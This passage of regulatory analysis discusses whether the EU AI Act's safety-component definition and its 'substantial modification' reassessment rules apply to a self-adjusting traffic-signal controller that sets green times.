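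It is less clear whether the Act covers a learning controller that only sets green times. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A signal controller could meet the second part of that definition. But a recital, which guides interpretation, describes the safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect people but aren't needed for the system to function. A controller doesn't fit that description, because a junction can't run without it. A supplier could also argue that a fixed yellow and an independent conflict monitor keep a faulty controller from endangering anyone. If regulators accepted that argument, suppliers would have a commercial reason to keep safety limits outside the learning software.

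For systems the Act covers, the 2024 text requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Changes that a learning system makes to itself don't count if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A provider could therefore have a range of green times assessed once and let the controller adjust them within that range. Cutting the minimum yellow later would probably require a new assessment, but for road traffic systems the provider carries out that assessment itself.
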